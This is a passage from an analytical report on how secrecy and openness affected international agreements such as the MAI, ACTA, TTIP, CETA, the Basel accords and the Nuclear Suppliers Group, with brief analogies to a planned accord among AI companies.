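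The best evidence that closed talks increased the opposition comes from the trade unions. The OECD regularly consulted business and union federations through two standing committees, but for most of the talks it had no such arrangement with other groups. Lalumière and Landau reported that unions represented on the union committee were generally less hostile than other organisations, in France and elsewhere, and attributed this to the consultation. The CGT, a large French union federation without a seat on the committee, wanted to restart the negotiation from scratch. The comparison is rough, because the CGT was also further to the left and might have opposed the agreement even with a seat.

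### What ended the talks

Campaigners and much of the press credited the campaign with defeating the agreement. Chomsky's *Hordes of Vigilantes Popular Elements Defeat MAI for Now* quotes a Canadian newspaper's verdict that OECD governments "were no match" for grassroots groups with computers and internet access. Henderson gives at least as much weight to disagreement among the governments. The United States wanted to limit investment screening and exceptions for culture and for regional blocs such as the European Union. The Europeans wanted the agreement to bind the American states and to stop the United States from punishing foreign companies that invested in Cuba, Iran or Libya. Neither side expected to get much of what it wanted.

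Business lost interest too. The negotiators had left taxation almost entirely out of the agreement, few emerging countries seemed likely to join, and long lists of exceptions reduced its value further. The American list alone ran to about 400 pages. Companies also disliked the proposed clauses on labour and the environment. Governments had strengthened these clauses partly to satisfy campaigners, who still opposed the agreement.

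In *The Political Economy Of The Multilateral Agreement On Investment*, Rugman calls President Clinton's failure to get "fast track" authority in autumn 1997 the most important single reason the agreement failed, but elsewhere gives the campaigners' influence as the real reason. Under fast track, Congress agrees to vote on a trade deal without amending it. Fast track may not have applied to the investment agreement, because Congress's own researchers expected it to go to the Senate as a treaty, which needs a two-thirds vote under a different procedure (Congressional Research Service, *Multilateral Agreement on Investment*). The lack of fast track was therefore probably more a sign of weak support in Congress than a legal obstacle. Many of the groups that fought the investment agreement had also fought fast track, so Rugman's explanation partly overlaps with the campaigners' own.

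The order of events supports both explanations. The campaign can hardly explain the missed deadline of May 1997, because campaigners had only just obtained the text and the governments were already far apart. But disagreement among governments does not explain why France went from calling the agreement reasonable in October 1997 to setting conditions in February 1998. Public protest is the obvious explanation. Henderson and Graham (in *Fighting the Wrong Enemy*) both treat the French withdrawal as the event that ended the talks.

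The other governments also seem to have stopped caring much about the agreement. It was to be a free-standing treaty, so the other 28 members could in principle have continued without France, but they gave up within two months. The Government of Canada wrote in *Multilateral Agreement on Investment (MAI)* that the end of the talks brought "clarity and closure". The other members might have continued without France if the agreement had been more valuable, though France might have stayed if it had been less controversial.

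The two causes also reinforced each other. If the negotiators had met their first deadline, campaigners would have had little time to organise before the governments signed. Disagreement gave the campaigners an extra year and a half, during which they made it harder for the governments to compromise. UNCTAD similarly attributes the failure to unresolved disputes, public opposition, fading business support and the election of centre-left governments with other priorities.

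It is harder to say how much of the opposition came from secrecy. Jospin began his withdrawal speech by saying that the talks had lacked real transparency, but most of the speech was about sovereignty, the American exceptions and the absence of developing countries (Assemblée nationale, *Question au Gouvernement n° 823*). Secrecy probably made the opposition larger and angrier, but an openly negotiated agreement with the same terms would still have had many opponents.

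### Did the critics misread the text?

Neumayer (1999), in *Multilateral agreement on investment*, argues that the critics misunderstood what the agreement would have done. Neumayer found misperceptions in both the radical criticism from campaigners and the milder criticism from parliamentary inquiries.

The rule on indirect expropriation produced the most alarming claims. *Rage Against the Machine*, an article in Dollars & Sense, warned that investors could challenge "nearly any government action or policy", from taxes to consumer protection. But the chairman of the negotiations assured ministers in the OECD's April 1998 report, *Multilateral Agreement on Investment*, that normal, non-discriminatory regulation would not count as expropriation.

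Earlier publication could have corrected some of the exaggeration. The chairman's assurance came months after the leak, when opponents had already settled on their reading. If the OECD had published its drafts from the start, lawyers on both sides could have argued about the wording while it was still easy to change. Publication might also have helped readers understand the status of the text, since readers of a leaked draft can easily mistake a proposal for a decision. A note in a consolidated draft, OECD's *L’Accord multilatéral sur l’investissement*, explains that its provisions came mainly from expert groups and that the negotiating group had not adopted them.

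The main objection would probably have survived. After months on the subject, Lalumière and Landau still thought that arbitrators might rule against public regulations that lowered the value of an investment. They pointed out that this had already happened under NAFTA, although Ethyl's case, at least, ended in a settlement rather than a ruling. The chairman's assurance also left open who would decide which regulations were normal. If investors could bring claims, that decision would fall to arbitrators.

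Neumayer's argument is a reason to doubt that publication would have settled the matter. Parliamentary inquiries had the time and staff to study the text, so if they misread it too, access was not enough to prevent mistakes. If they read it correctly, publication would have spread a sound objection sooner. Either way, negotiators would have heard the objection while they could still easily narrow the clause or drop investor claims. The same objection to investor claims returned in later trade talks between the European Union and the United States.

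### Failure before any vote

No parliament ever voted on ratifying the agreement. The prospect of losing voters over it was enough to weaken ministers' support, as Putnam's two-level game would predict.

The investment agreement was unusually vulnerable because its text was unfinished when it leaked. Governments could not easily defend terms they had not agreed on, while opponents could attack the most alarming version of every disputed clause. The leak exposed the negotiators to public criticism too late for them to benefit from early objections. The White House AI accord avoided this problem because the public first saw it on the day the companies signed. The AI companies' planned standards body and any future treaty on testing could still face it.

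France also had little to lose by leaving the talks. European Union countries, where foreign investment was already largely free, received more than half of French investment abroad in the mid-1990s. Emerging markets, where a treaty would have helped French companies more, received only 17% in 1997, and most of those countries were not in the talks. Lalumière and Landau concluded that, within the OECD, an agreement was neither indispensable nor urgent. A government that badly needed the agreement would have had more reason to keep negotiating despite the protests.

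## The Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement, 2007 to 2012

The Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement, or ACTA, got much further than the investment agreement. Its negotiators finished the text, and the European Union and 30 governments signed it. The European Parliament rejected it on 4 July 2012 by 478 votes to 39, with 165 abstentions. Secrecy had angered campaigners since 2008, but large protests began only in January 2012. By then the final text had been public for eight months, and the negotiators had already dropped some of its harshest parts.

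### What the agreement would have required

ACTA was meant to make countries enforce intellectual property rights more strictly. It covered trademarks, patents and copyright, so it dealt with fake Gucci handbags and fake medicines as well as music and films online, according to Fortune's *How social media killed ACTA* (2012).

The most disputed clauses concerned copyright. Governments would have had to impose criminal penalties for deliberate piracy "on a commercial scale", which included commercial activities for "direct or indirect economic or commercial advantage". They would also have had to punish aiding and abetting and provide fast remedies against online infringement. They could choose whether to let officials order an internet provider to identify a subscriber whose account was allegedly used to infringe copyright. In *Support for ACTA wanes following mass protests*, a critical analysis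 in the civil liberties journal Statewatch, Rowlands argued that the clause on aiding and abetting could make providers liable for what their subscribers downloaded. Providers would then have had a strong reason to monitor their subscribers.

Health campaigners also worried about access to generic medicines, which are cheaper copies of branded drugs. A generic can be legal in the countries that make and buy it but infringe a patent in a country it passes through on the way. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières said ACTA would have favoured patented medicines and restricted access to affordable generics.

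### Why the sponsors avoided the existing organisations

The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, TRIPS, already set minimum standards of enforcement for all members, but the American government wanted higher ones. Stanford McCoy, who led the American delegation in the first four rounds of talks, said in a sworn court statement that digital copying had become fast and easy and that counterfeiters had grown more sophisticated. In May 2006 the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) proposed that a group of countries with strong intellectual property protection set a higher "TRIPS-plus" standard among themselves. It approached Japan first. Formal talks opened in June 2008, and the group came to include the EU, Switzerland, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, South Korea, Singapore, Mexico and Morocco.

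The countries that the agreement mainly targeted were outside this group. Rowlands cites a leaked American cable in which a Japanese official said that the agreement was meant to address problems in countries such as China, Russia and Brazil. Neither these three countries nor India took part in the talks. They could have objected to the text if it had been negotiated in the WTO or in the World Intellectual Property Organization, the United Nations agency for intellectual property. Farrand notes in *Lobbying and Lawmaking in the European Union* that legal scholars criticised the choice of forum as a deliberate way to deny China and India a real say. As with the investment agreement, a small group would write the rules and let others join later.

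### Who could read the drafts

The negotiating governments agreed to keep their documents confidential. Under the arrangement in USTR's *Maintaining Confidentiality of Documents*, they could show drafts to officials, and to outsiders who took part in a government's domestic consultation and needed to see them. The handling rules were relaxed, allowing governments to send drafts by ordinary email and keep them in a locked filing cabinet.

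The American government nevertheless treated the drafts as a matter of national security. *U.S. Government Says ACTA a National Security Secret* (Geist, 2009) reported that it gave this reason in March 2009 for refusing to release several documents. KEI, an advocacy group that works on access to knowledge and medicines, was refused seven papers for the same reason, including EU proposals on border measures and a Canadian paper on how to run the agreement. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued. By January 2009 USTR had given it 159 pages and withheld 1,362.

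McCoy defended the policy with the familiar argument that negotiators bargain more flexibly in private, and pointed out that USTR had twice invited public comments and had held a public meeting in September 2008. But most respondents had not seen a draft, so they had to guess what they were commenting on.

Industry advisers could read the drafts, which USTR posted on a secure website for members of its official advisory committees, who had security clearances. The committee on intellectual property represented the film, music, software and publishing industries, along with one health organisation, the Global Health Council. Its 19 members included people from Time Warner, Merck and the Recording Industry Association of America, according to KEI's *Who are the cleared advisors that have access to secret ACTA documents?* Consumers Union, a consumer group with a seat on another committee, could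 also read the texts.

In 2009 USTR widened access slightly by letting 42 people see its proposed chapter on the internet, 32 of them under non-disclosure agreements. It at first refused to name them, again on national security grounds. KEI's *White House shares the ACTA Internet text with 42 Washington insiders* (2009) published the names after a freedom of information request. Most worked for companies or trade associations, including News Corporation and Sony Pictures. Public Knowledge, one of two public-interest groups on the list, said its staff had about an hour with the draft, in a room with American officials, and could not take a copy away. USTR presented these viewings as an increase in transparency, but they also weakened its case for secrecy. It was hard to argue that releasing the draft to the public would endanger national security after showing it to News Corporation's lobbyists.

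Everyone else relied on leaks. WikiLeaks published a paper on the initial positions in May 2008. An EU analysis of the internet chapter leaked around the start of December 2009 (Geist, 2009, *Global ACTA Coverage Picks Up Again*). The French digital rights group La Quadrature du Net released drafts in 2009 and 2010. Legislators knew no more than the public. A large majority of the European Parliament backed a resolution demanding access to all the documents (Crespy and Parks, 2017, *The connection between parliamentary and extra-parliamentary opposition in the EU*). The EU officially released a draft in April 2010, and the European Commission, which negotiated for the EU, published the final version on 27 May 2011.

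### From signature to rejection

Eight countries, including the United States and Japan, signed ACTA in October 2011. EU governments adopted it that December, without debate, at a meeting about agriculture and fisheries. The EU and 22 of its 27 member states signed in Tokyo on 26 January 2012.

By then Poles were already protesting in the streets. Estimates of the crowd in Kraków range from 15,000 (Farrand) to 30,000 (Iptegrity's *Polish protests force U-turn on ACTA*). Gracz's *Follow-up to the anti-ACTA protests* puts the national total at about 100,000 over several weeks. Hundreds of thousands more joined groups on social networks, according to Open Society Foundations' *ACTA, European Realpolitik, and Polish Society*.

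The day after the Tokyo ceremony, Kader Arif resigned as the European Parliament's rapporteur, the member who steers a proposal through and recommends how to vote. He called the process a "masquerade". On 3 February the Polish prime minister, Donald Tusk, suspended ratification, and two weeks later he admitted that signing had been a mistake. Six other central and eastern European governments halted their own ratification procedures. Germany, which had not yet signed, said it would wait for the European Parliament. On 11 February people demonstrated in more than 200 European cities. Estimates for Germany alone range from 25,000 (Farrand) to 100,000 (Rowlands).

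The Commission tried to slow the process by announcing on 22 February that it would ask the EU's Court of Justice whether ACTA was compatible with fundamental rights, which would probably have taken one to two years. The Parliament did not wait for the court, and its committees on trade, industry, legal affairs, civil liberties and development all opposed the agreement (Jasserand, 2012, *European Parliament*). The Parliament also received a petition with 2.8 million signatures from around the world.

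On the day of the vote, conservative members asked to postpone it until the Court had ruled, and lost by 420 votes to 255. Many of them then abstained, according to a press release from the European Parliament (2012). ACTA therefore had more support than its 39 votes in favour. But it would still have lost, by 478 to 204, if all 165 abstainers had voted for it.

### The Parliament's new veto

The Lisbon Treaty, in force since December 2009, gave the European Parliament a veto over virtually every EU trade agreement, and ACTA was the first it rejected. The rejection meant that neither the EU nor any individual member state could join, according to the European Parliament's *Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement (ACTA)* (2012).

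ACTA could also be blocked in the member states, which all had to ratify it, but campaigners concentrated on the Parliament because they regarded the Commission as hostile and most of the governments had signed. Members of the Parliament were easier to meet, and Crespy and Parks argue that the Parliament was keen to show what it could do with its new power. The Parliament could not amend the text, so a member who disliked only the internet clauses had to accept them or reject the whole agreement, including the uncontroversial rules on fake handbags.

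In the United States, by contrast, the president signed ACTA as an executive agreement, without asking the Senate. Americans plainly cared about the subject, since three months later they forced Congress to shelve two bills against online piracy. But Congress was not due to vote on ACTA, so opponents had no vote to win. Opponents of the White House AI accord are in a similar position.

### Why the crowds came so late

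When the Polish protests began, an official draft had been public for 21 months. That draft, from April 2010, would have extended criminal penalties to deliberate infringement with no financial motive, whereas the final text referred to commercial activities. Early drafts had also required countries to disconnect persistent infringers from the internet, but the negotiators had removed that requirement. According to Crespy and Parks, the campaigners in Brussels were losing heart in late 2011 and considering a legal challenge instead.

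Press coverage followed the same pattern. Farrand found 25 stories about ACTA on BBC News and in two British newspapers from the announcement of the talks to the end of 2011, a period of more than three years. These outlets ran 39 in the six months or so before the vote, about ten times the earlier rate.

The main reason for the timing was an American campaign against two bills. The Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA), introduced in the House of Representatives in October 2011, would have made internet providers block access to websites used for copyright infringement. The Protect IP Act (PIPA) was similar. Critics feared that such blocking would be used for censorship, and providers worried about their own liability. On 18 January 2012, thousands of websites, including Wikipedia and Reddit, replaced their pages with a black screen and information on how to contact Congress. Two days later, SOPA's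 sponsor postponed the bill.

Europeans also saw websites go black. According to the activist rysiek (2012), in *Subjectively on Anti-ACTA in Poland*, Polish officials mentioned the plan to sign ACTA at a meeting with civil society groups only hours after the blackout ended. Polish media had been covering the American bills for more than a week, and ACTA looked like a version that would apply in Poland. Powell (2016), in *Network exceptionalism*, traces how online culture, the news media and campaigners against SOPA and ACTA all spread the same idea of the internet as an exceptional place.

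The largest early protests were in Poland, which the blackout does not explain. Many Poles remembered communist censorship, and Farrand notes that the communist government had used copyright as a tool of censorship. Polish internet users had also helped defeat an internet filtering plan two years earlier. An article in the Polish magazine Krytyka Polityczna pointed to grievances such as insecure jobs and unaffordable housing, which had little to do with copyright and had not led to comparable protests before. If that is right, some of the marchers would have protested against something else.

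### Were people afraid of the text?

Many people feared what ACTA would do. David Martin, the British Social Democrat who replaced Arif, called the text too vague and recommended rejecting it because he thought the possible threats to civil liberties outweighed the benefits.

ACTA's supporters replied that its critics had exaggerated. Horten (2012) reported in *ACTA protests set DeGucht on counter-attack* that Karel De Gucht, the EU's trade commissioner, told a parliamentary committee that the "nightmare vision" of the agreement had no basis in reality. Daniel Caspary, a German conservative, said in DW's *Matter closed* (2012) that ACTA would have changed nothing for EU citizens. He blamed much of the misinformation on leaked drafts and on videos about clauses the treaty did not contain, but accepted that ACTA's supporters could have informed people better.

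The sponsors had a point about the videos, at least where the videos described rules that the negotiators had dropped. But the final text still gave careful readers reason to worry, because it did not make clear how small an "indirect economic advantage" could be and still count. Courts might have disagreed about whether a hobby website that earned a little from advertising qualified. EU law also had no criminal penalties for copyright infringement, so Caspary's assurance depended on each country's existing law. The Parliament voted before the Court could settle the question.

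Objections to the content cannot explain the timing, because the text did not change between May 2011 and the vote. In November 2010 the Parliament had called ACTA a step in the right direction. Strict copyright rules also do not always provoke a backlash. The EU passed a directive on enforcing intellectual property in 2004, and Farrand found only six British press stories about it. Wolters Kluwer's *ACTA in Poland*, an article on a legal blog, joked that 99.9% of Poles still did not know the directive existed. ACTA added criminal penalties that the directive lacked, but that hardly seems enough to explain the mass protests in freezing weather.

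### What the secrecy contributed

People who disagreed about copyright could still unite in objecting to the secrecy. The European Parliament passed the resolution on access to documents by a large majority when opponents of the agreement's content were still a minority there. Crespy and Parks think the Parliament's opposition began with this early resentment of the Commission.

The secrecy also made it harder to believe that the text had improved. When the Commission sent the Parliament a second draft, inconsistencies led some members to suspect that somebody had removed the passages most likely to cause opposition. A leak had shown that negotiators once wanted to disconnect file-sharers, so campaigners had reason to look for the same idea in softer words, and they did. After the clause was gone, Rowlands cited an internal parliamentary document as a sign that countries might still impose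 disconnection under ACTA.

In Poland, the most recent grievance was against the national government. Rysiek writes that in May 2011 the government promised to halt work on ACTA until it had answered civil society groups' questions. Eight months later, the same groups learned that it would sign within a week. One protest organiser, quoted by Farrand, complained, "They promised openness – nothing." The government could have kept its promise even though the treaty had been negotiated in secret, and the protests might then have been smaller, or come later, when memories of the blackout had faded.

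The evidence is not good enough to show exactly how much each factor contributed to ACTA's defeat. The SOPA blackout probably determined when people protested, and the internet clauses gave them something to fear. The years of secrecy made the sponsors' reassurances less credible and helped opponents win over members of the Parliament who had no strong views on copyright. In 2019 much the same coalition failed to stop an EU copyright directive, despite large protests. The directive was ordinary legislation, which the Parliament could amend, so its passage is some reason to think the way ACTA was made mattered. But by 2019 politicians had also become much more suspicious of the technology companies on the protesters' side. Survey experiments test the effect of closed negotiation more cleanly.

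### How groups with little money won

ACTA had the support of the International Chamber of Commerce, the main German industry federation and many music and film associations. Dür and Mateo (2014) argue that a few citizen groups with small budgets defeated these associations through a feedback loop. In their account, the groups raised public interest in ACTA, the interest drew in more groups, and the growing opposition persuaded decision-makers to turn against the agreement.

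The evidence comes from 80 interviews with groups on both sides, carried out in late 2012 and early 2013 in five countries and among European and transnational organisations. Dür and Mateo, in *Interest Group Influence in International Governance*, add that publicity changed which kind of lobbying worked. Business associations were used to talking to officials in private, and they were badly prepared when public involvement forced them to campaign openly as well.

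Campaigners interviewed after a surprising victory may give themselves too much credit. The Polish protests suggest that the loop did not start entirely with organised groups. Rysiek, who worked with the established organisations, describes the marches as spontaneous. The organisations supplied documents and legal advice, tried to keep the protests peaceful, and asked everyone to leave party banners at home so that anarchists and right-wing activists could march together. They had worked on the obscure treaty for years, so journalists and new protesters could go to them with questions.

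Crespy and Parks explain how the street protests influenced the Parliament's vote. They interviewed key participants in Brussels and studied the campaign online. Digital rights groups had been working with the Greens in the Parliament since early 2010, helped by newly elected members from the Swedish Pirate Party, which campaigned for looser copyright rules. This alliance was too small to win and did not organise the Polish marches, but it already knew whom to approach when they began. Groups with a reputation for expertise lobbied the more receptive conservatives, while groups with local members worked on undecided Social Democrats and Liberals. La Quadrature du Net built an online tool that let people phone their representatives, and Polish members of the Parliament received more than 100,000 emails.

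Protest achieved much less where no institution could veto the decision. Crespy and Parks compare ACTA with the EU's response to the financial crisis. Large crowds occupied public squares in 2011, but governments made the main decisions among themselves, and the protests did not change EU policy. By contrast, the European Parliament twice rejected a directive on port services after unions and parts of the industry campaigned both inside and outside Parliament. Crespy and Parks aim to build a theory rather than test one, and a few chosen cases cannot show how often protest combined with a veto succeeds. Still, the contrast supports the view that ACTA's opponents needed both mass protest and Parliament's veto.

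### What was left of ACTA

ACTA needed six ratifications to take effect, and on the day of the Parliament's vote it had none. Martin declared it dead everywhere. The Canadian law professor Michael Geist was more cautious, telling New and Ermert (2012), in *European Parliament Rejection Puts ACTA Future In Doubt*, that it was badly damaged but that other countries might still go ahead. Switzerland was already holding back its signature, partly to see what the EU would do. Japan ratified later in 2012, but ACTA never got the other five ratifications it needed, so it never took effect, even in countries whose parliaments had not rejected it.

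The policy behind ACTA survived better than the treaty. Martin said after the vote that Europe still had to protect its intellectual property, and in May 2013 the Parliament asked for strong protection of it in the planned trade agreement with the United States. This time it wanted the protected areas "precisely and clearly defined". The Commission later began to publish more of its negotiating papers.

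## Other agreements compared: closed ones that lasted and open ones that were attacked

Researchers study the investment and anti-counterfeiting agreements because they collapsed, so these cases cannot show how often closed negotiation ends in collapse. Suppose that governments negotiate 200 agreements in private and 10 in the open, and that four of the private ones and one of the open ones collapse. Closed agreements then collapse 2% of the time and open ones 10% of the time. Yet someone who looks only at the five failures will find that 80% of them came from closed talks, and may conclude that secrecy is dangerous. Estimating the real risk requires a list that includes the agreements nobody protested about.

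The closest thing to such a list covers the European Union's trade talks. In *Towards Explaining Varying Degrees of Politicization of EU Trade Agreement Negotiations*, De Bièvre and Poletti (2020) rated 14 negotiations on whether the general public knew and cared about them, whether opinions became polarised, and whether groups other than the usual trade lobbies joined in. Only two met all three conditions: the Transatlantic Trade and Investment Partnership (TTIP) with the United States and the Comprehensive Economic and Trade Agreement (CETA) with Canada. Eight met none, including the talks with Japan and South Korea and the investment talks with China. The other four met one or two. These yes-or-no ratings are the researchers' own judgments, which they checked with colleagues.

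The EU had usually kept its negotiating texts secret, so most of the talks that drew little protest were closed. TTIP became the most open trade negotiation the EU had ever held, but the European Commission opened it up because people were already protesting, which suggests that openness didn't cause the protests. Governments probably publish more when they expect trouble, so a simple comparison makes openness look worse than it is.

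### TTIP: opening the talks after the protests had begun

The EU and the United States started negotiating TTIP in mid-2013. They wanted to remove tariffs and, more ambitiously, to reduce differences between their regulations on everything from food to cars. At first the public could not read either side's proposals or the mandate that EU governments had given the Commission. *How Much Is Enough* (Gheyle and De Ville, 2017) reports that more than 80 European and American organisations soon wrote to the presidents on both sides to object to the closed negotiations.

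The Commission and the governments responded in stages:

- In January 2014 the Commission set up an advisory group of business, union and civil society representatives. Its 16 members could read EU proposals in a reading room, under strict conditions.
- In October 2014 the governments published the mandate, 16 months after they had approved it.
- In November 2014 the new trade commissioner, Cecilia Malmström, promised to publish EU proposals, open the reading room to all members of the European Parliament, and classify fewer documents.
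- In January 2015 the Commission put eight proposed chapters online, with leaflets to explain them.

One Commission official told Heldt that 97% of the negotiating texts eventually became public. But some of the most important ones stayed secret. The Commission withheld its offers on tariffs and other market access, where it expected to trade one concession for another. The United States published none of its proposals and asked the Commission not to release them or the consolidated drafts. Members of the European and national parliaments could read these drafts but could not discuss them in public.

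The opposition kept growing. In March 2015, 375 organisations demanded that all the texts be made public. That autumn about 200,000 people marched in Berlin, although Germany stood to gain more than most countries from the agreement. In May 2016 Greenpeace published leaked consolidated chapters, which showed the public the American positions in detail for the first time. The talks stalled in September 2016, when several EU governments turned against them, and stopped soon after President Trump took office in January 2017.

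### Did partial disclosure make things worse?

Heldt's evidence is too thin to show that partial disclosure made the protests grow and the talks fail. Heldt used official documents and interviewed Commission and government officials in Brussels in January 2016. Those officials could describe how disclosure had changed their work, but they could not know how large the protests would have been without it. There were also other reasons for the talks to fail. The United States cared more about its Pacific trade agreement, the two sides remained far apart, and Trump's election removed an American government that had wanted a deal.

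Gheyle and De Ville's simpler explanation for the continued complaints is that campaigners had asked for much more than they got. In 2014 the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, invited comments on the transparency of TTIP. Gheyle and De Ville analysed 49 of the replies, 33 of them from campaign groups and trade unions. Among those 33, the proposed texts were requested by 25, lists of officials' meetings with outsiders by 20, the consolidated drafts by 18 and the mandate by 16. EU governments released the mandate, and the Commission gradually published its proposals. But the Commission listed meetings only for its most senior people and never published a consolidated draft. The 16 business groups were mostly content, and mainly wanted the Commission to explain the talks better.

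Many of the groups also wanted to take part. Some asked for public consultations before and after every round of talks, and others for consultations on the draft mandate and the final text. The Commission offered little of this. It considered itself answerable to the governments and parliaments that had authorised it to negotiate, whereas the campaigners thought people affected by an agreement should have a say in it. Publishing more documents could not settle that disagreement. In terms of the four meanings of "closed", the Commission improved access to texts but hardly changed who took part in the talks.

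It is also possible that the campaigners simply disliked TTIP and found secrecy a convenient complaint they could all agree on. Gheyle and De Ville admit they cannot rule this out, but they note that the groups demanded openness early, when they could still hope to change the agreement, and had made similar demands since the 1990s. This suggests the demands were sincere, though a group can sincerely want to see the drafts and still intend to oppose whatever is in them.

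The Commission's internal attitude may not have helped. *Selling TTIP*, a study of Commission papers released under freedom of information rules, found that officials mostly treated public mobilisation as something to monitor and contain through public relations. A government with that attitude may choose which documents to publish by how persuasive they are, and critics are likely to notice.

### What 43 participants thought of the reforms

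*The Promise of Transparency* (Young and Ampntel Chafiz, 2019) reports interviews with 43 people in Belgium, Germany and Sweden in 2017 and 2018. Nineteen came from civil society, ten from government, nine from business and five from universities. Most of them strongly supported the Commission's reforms. They said that people could not trust a process without knowing its content, and that old-fashioned haggling was unsuitable for rules on health or the environment.

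Publication had practical benefits too. One lawyer noticed that an EU proposal was missing part of a sentence, and the Commission agreed. A business representative complained that opponents could claim anything about the American proposals, because nobody had a text to disprove it with. Some business interviewees worried that disclosure would weaken the negotiators. Others thought this hardly mattered, since the public would reject an agreement it considered illegitimate.

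Several interviewees wanted influence over the mandate, which decides what the talks are about. They also thought a mandate written for publication was likely to be vaguer, because governments are less willing to reveal their sensitive points in a public document.

Young and Ampntel Chafiz found that the reforms did not win over people who opposed deeper economic integration in principle. Their interviewees were professionals who could use a draft chapter on regulation, which most of the protesters in Berlin would never have read. The interviews took place after TTIP had stalled, so interviewees could approve of the Commission's reforms without helping the agreement along. The interviews are good evidence that disclosure improved the process for specialists, but they only weakly support the idea that it could have calmed a mass protest.

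### Asking the public about investor claims

The Commission paused talks on investor-state dispute settlement, TTIP's most unpopular element, in January 2014 and opened a public consultation that received about 150,000 replies. According to Eliasson (2016), in *The Transatlantic Trade and Investment Partnership*, 97% were ready-made submissions from campaign groups, and 96% came from seven countries. Meunier and Czesana describe the same 97% as overwhelmingly negative. The replies show that campaigners could mobilise many people, but not what a typical European thought.

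In September 2015 the Commission proposed replacing private arbitration with a permanent court, with publicly appointed judges and a right of appeal. Campaigners called this too little, while American officials and business groups said it went too far. The consultation had asked people how to design investor protection, although many of them wanted to get rid of it. German Social Democrats in the European Parliament did respond to the concession. Heldt reports that the Commission made it partly to gain their support, since it would need their votes.

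Eliasson's interviews also suggest that campaigners did not expect secrecy to attract the most attention. The German organisation Campact tested differently worded messages on its email list. Messages that associated chicken with chemicals worked well, as did messages about companies suing governments before secret panels. A campaigner told Eliasson that they had "needed something to raise fears and capture attention". The secrecy in the messages about panels concerned future arbitration, which publishing the drafts would not have changed.

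### What disclosure did to the bargaining

Heldt found that the EU's openness did not lead the United States to make larger concessions. Commission officials told Heldt that it had strengthened their position, because American interest groups could read the EU's proposals and press their own government to accept them, and American negotiators could see that the EU was serious about what it had told its public. But this advantage seems to have been mostly the officials' perception. Openness also did not cause the feared harm to the EU's bargaining position, because the Commission published its opening positions but not how far it would compromise.

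Disclosure did make the Commission's work harder in other ways. Germany's economy minister, Sigmar Gabriel, complained publicly about its concessions and questioned whether the talks should continue. Because the public could request officials' emails, they also moved some discussions with the Americans to phone calls and in-person meetings, which left nothing to release. This shift matters to anyone who wants to open up a negotiation, but the evidence for it is largely one Commission official's account.

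Coremans looked for the same kind of evasion in the Commission's informal meetings with the European Parliament and did not find it. Members could now question the chief negotiator before each round as well as after it. The two findings are compatible because a negotiator has reason to hide a possible concession from an opponent's lobbyists but explain it privately to members of a parliament that will vote on the result.

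### Why Germany, and why not Japan?

Protests against TTIP varied widely between EU countries, even though the secrecy was the same in all of them. Eliasson counted 114 national groups campaigning against TTIP in Germany, 25 in the United Kingdom, and 15 each in Austria and France. Only four of the roughly 500 organisations in the main alliance against TTIP and CETA were Swedish, according to Young and Ampntel Chafiz. Secrecy may have been necessary for the protests, but it cannot explain why they were so much larger in Germany than in Sweden. Meunier and Czesana suggest that German anger about newly revealed American spying played a part.

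Negotiations on CETA, the EU's trade agreement with Canada, opened in 2009 but drew little public interest until the campaign against TTIP spread to CETA, around the time the negotiators finished. In October 2016 the parliament of Wallonia, a Belgian region of 3.6 million people, held up the signing until the EU and Canada drafted a legally binding statement on how to interpret the text. The European Parliament then approved CETA, and most of it has applied provisionally since September 2017. This closed agreement therefore took effect despite serious opposition, including from a parliament that could veto it.

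Japan makes an even more awkward comparison for any single explanation. De Bièvre and Poletti use it to test three popular ones:

- **A parliamentary veto.** The European Parliament could have rejected the Japanese agreement just as it could have rejected TTIP, but hardly anyone campaigned for it to do so.
- **Far-reaching content.** In services, the EU offered Japan more than it offered the United States. It opened every sector to Japanese companies except those it listed, whereas in TTIP it proposed to open only the sectors on a list.
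- **A powerful partner.** Europeans might fear having to accept the rules of an economy as large as their own. But Japan's economy is much larger than Canada's, and only the agreement with Canada caused an uproar.

De Bièvre and Poletti conclude that such conditions make a backlash possible, and that campaigners then decide whether to start one. This is plausible but not very useful for prediction, because it doesn't explain why campaigners chose TTIP. De Bièvre and Poletti did not test secrecy as an explanation, but it would have failed in the same way, because the talks with Japan were less open than those on TTIP. Greenpeace leaked texts from the Japanese talks in June 2017, and no comparable protests followed. Meunier and Czesana note that the EU dealt with investor protection separately from the Japanese trade agreement, which may have left opponents without their best argument.

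### Two closed clubs that lasted

Some small groups of governments have made rules in private for decades. In 1974, after a German bank's failure caused losses in several countries, the central bank governors of a group of rich economies set up the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision. Its 1988 accord required internationally active banks to hold capital (shareholders' money that can absorb losses) worth at least 8% of their assets, with riskier assets counting for more. The accord had no legal force, but more than 100 countries eventually wrote it into their own rules.

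Few people have ever protested against the Basel accords, although the accords influence who can get a mortgage and at what price. The effects are indirect and the rules are dull, which fits Scharpf's argument that people demand less legitimacy on subjects they don't much care about. Even after the 2008 financial crisis discredited the second accord, governments wrote a third instead of closing the Basel Committee.

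From 1999 the committee also published drafts of the second accord and asked for comments, which came mostly from banks, but its meetings stayed private. This resembles the mix of private talks and published texts that did well in the break-even example. However, the closed 1988 accord lasted too, so we cannot tell from Basel whether publication kept the system going.

Banks have caused the Basel rules more trouble than the public has. In 2023 American regulators proposed their version of the final part of the third accord, and the banks paid for a national advertising campaign against it. A year later the regulators announced they would roughly halve the planned increase in capital requirements for the largest banks. An AI company could similarly accept a common standard and then lobby against the national rule that would enforce it.

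The Nuclear Suppliers Group is closer to the AI agreements in one respect, because it began with the few countries that could supply a dangerous technology. India tested a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Seven supplier governments, including the United States and the Soviet Union, then met secretly in London to agree on conditions for nuclear exports. The International Atomic Energy Agency published their guidelines in 1978. Members apply the guidelines, which are not a treaty, through their own export licences. The group has since grown to 48 governments, which decide by consensus and in private.

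Developing countries complained that the suppliers had formed a cartel to deny them technology. They had no vote in the group and could put little pressure on its members because they needed to buy from them. The group has lasted a long time, but it went through a period of near neglect and held no plenary meeting between 1978 and 1991. It revived after the 1991 Gulf War, when inspectors discovered how much equipment Iraq had bought abroad for a secret weapons programme. An accord among AI companies could similarly lie dormant for years and recover after an accident, if enough of its members still existed and still wanted it.

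### The Pacific agreement that lost its largest member

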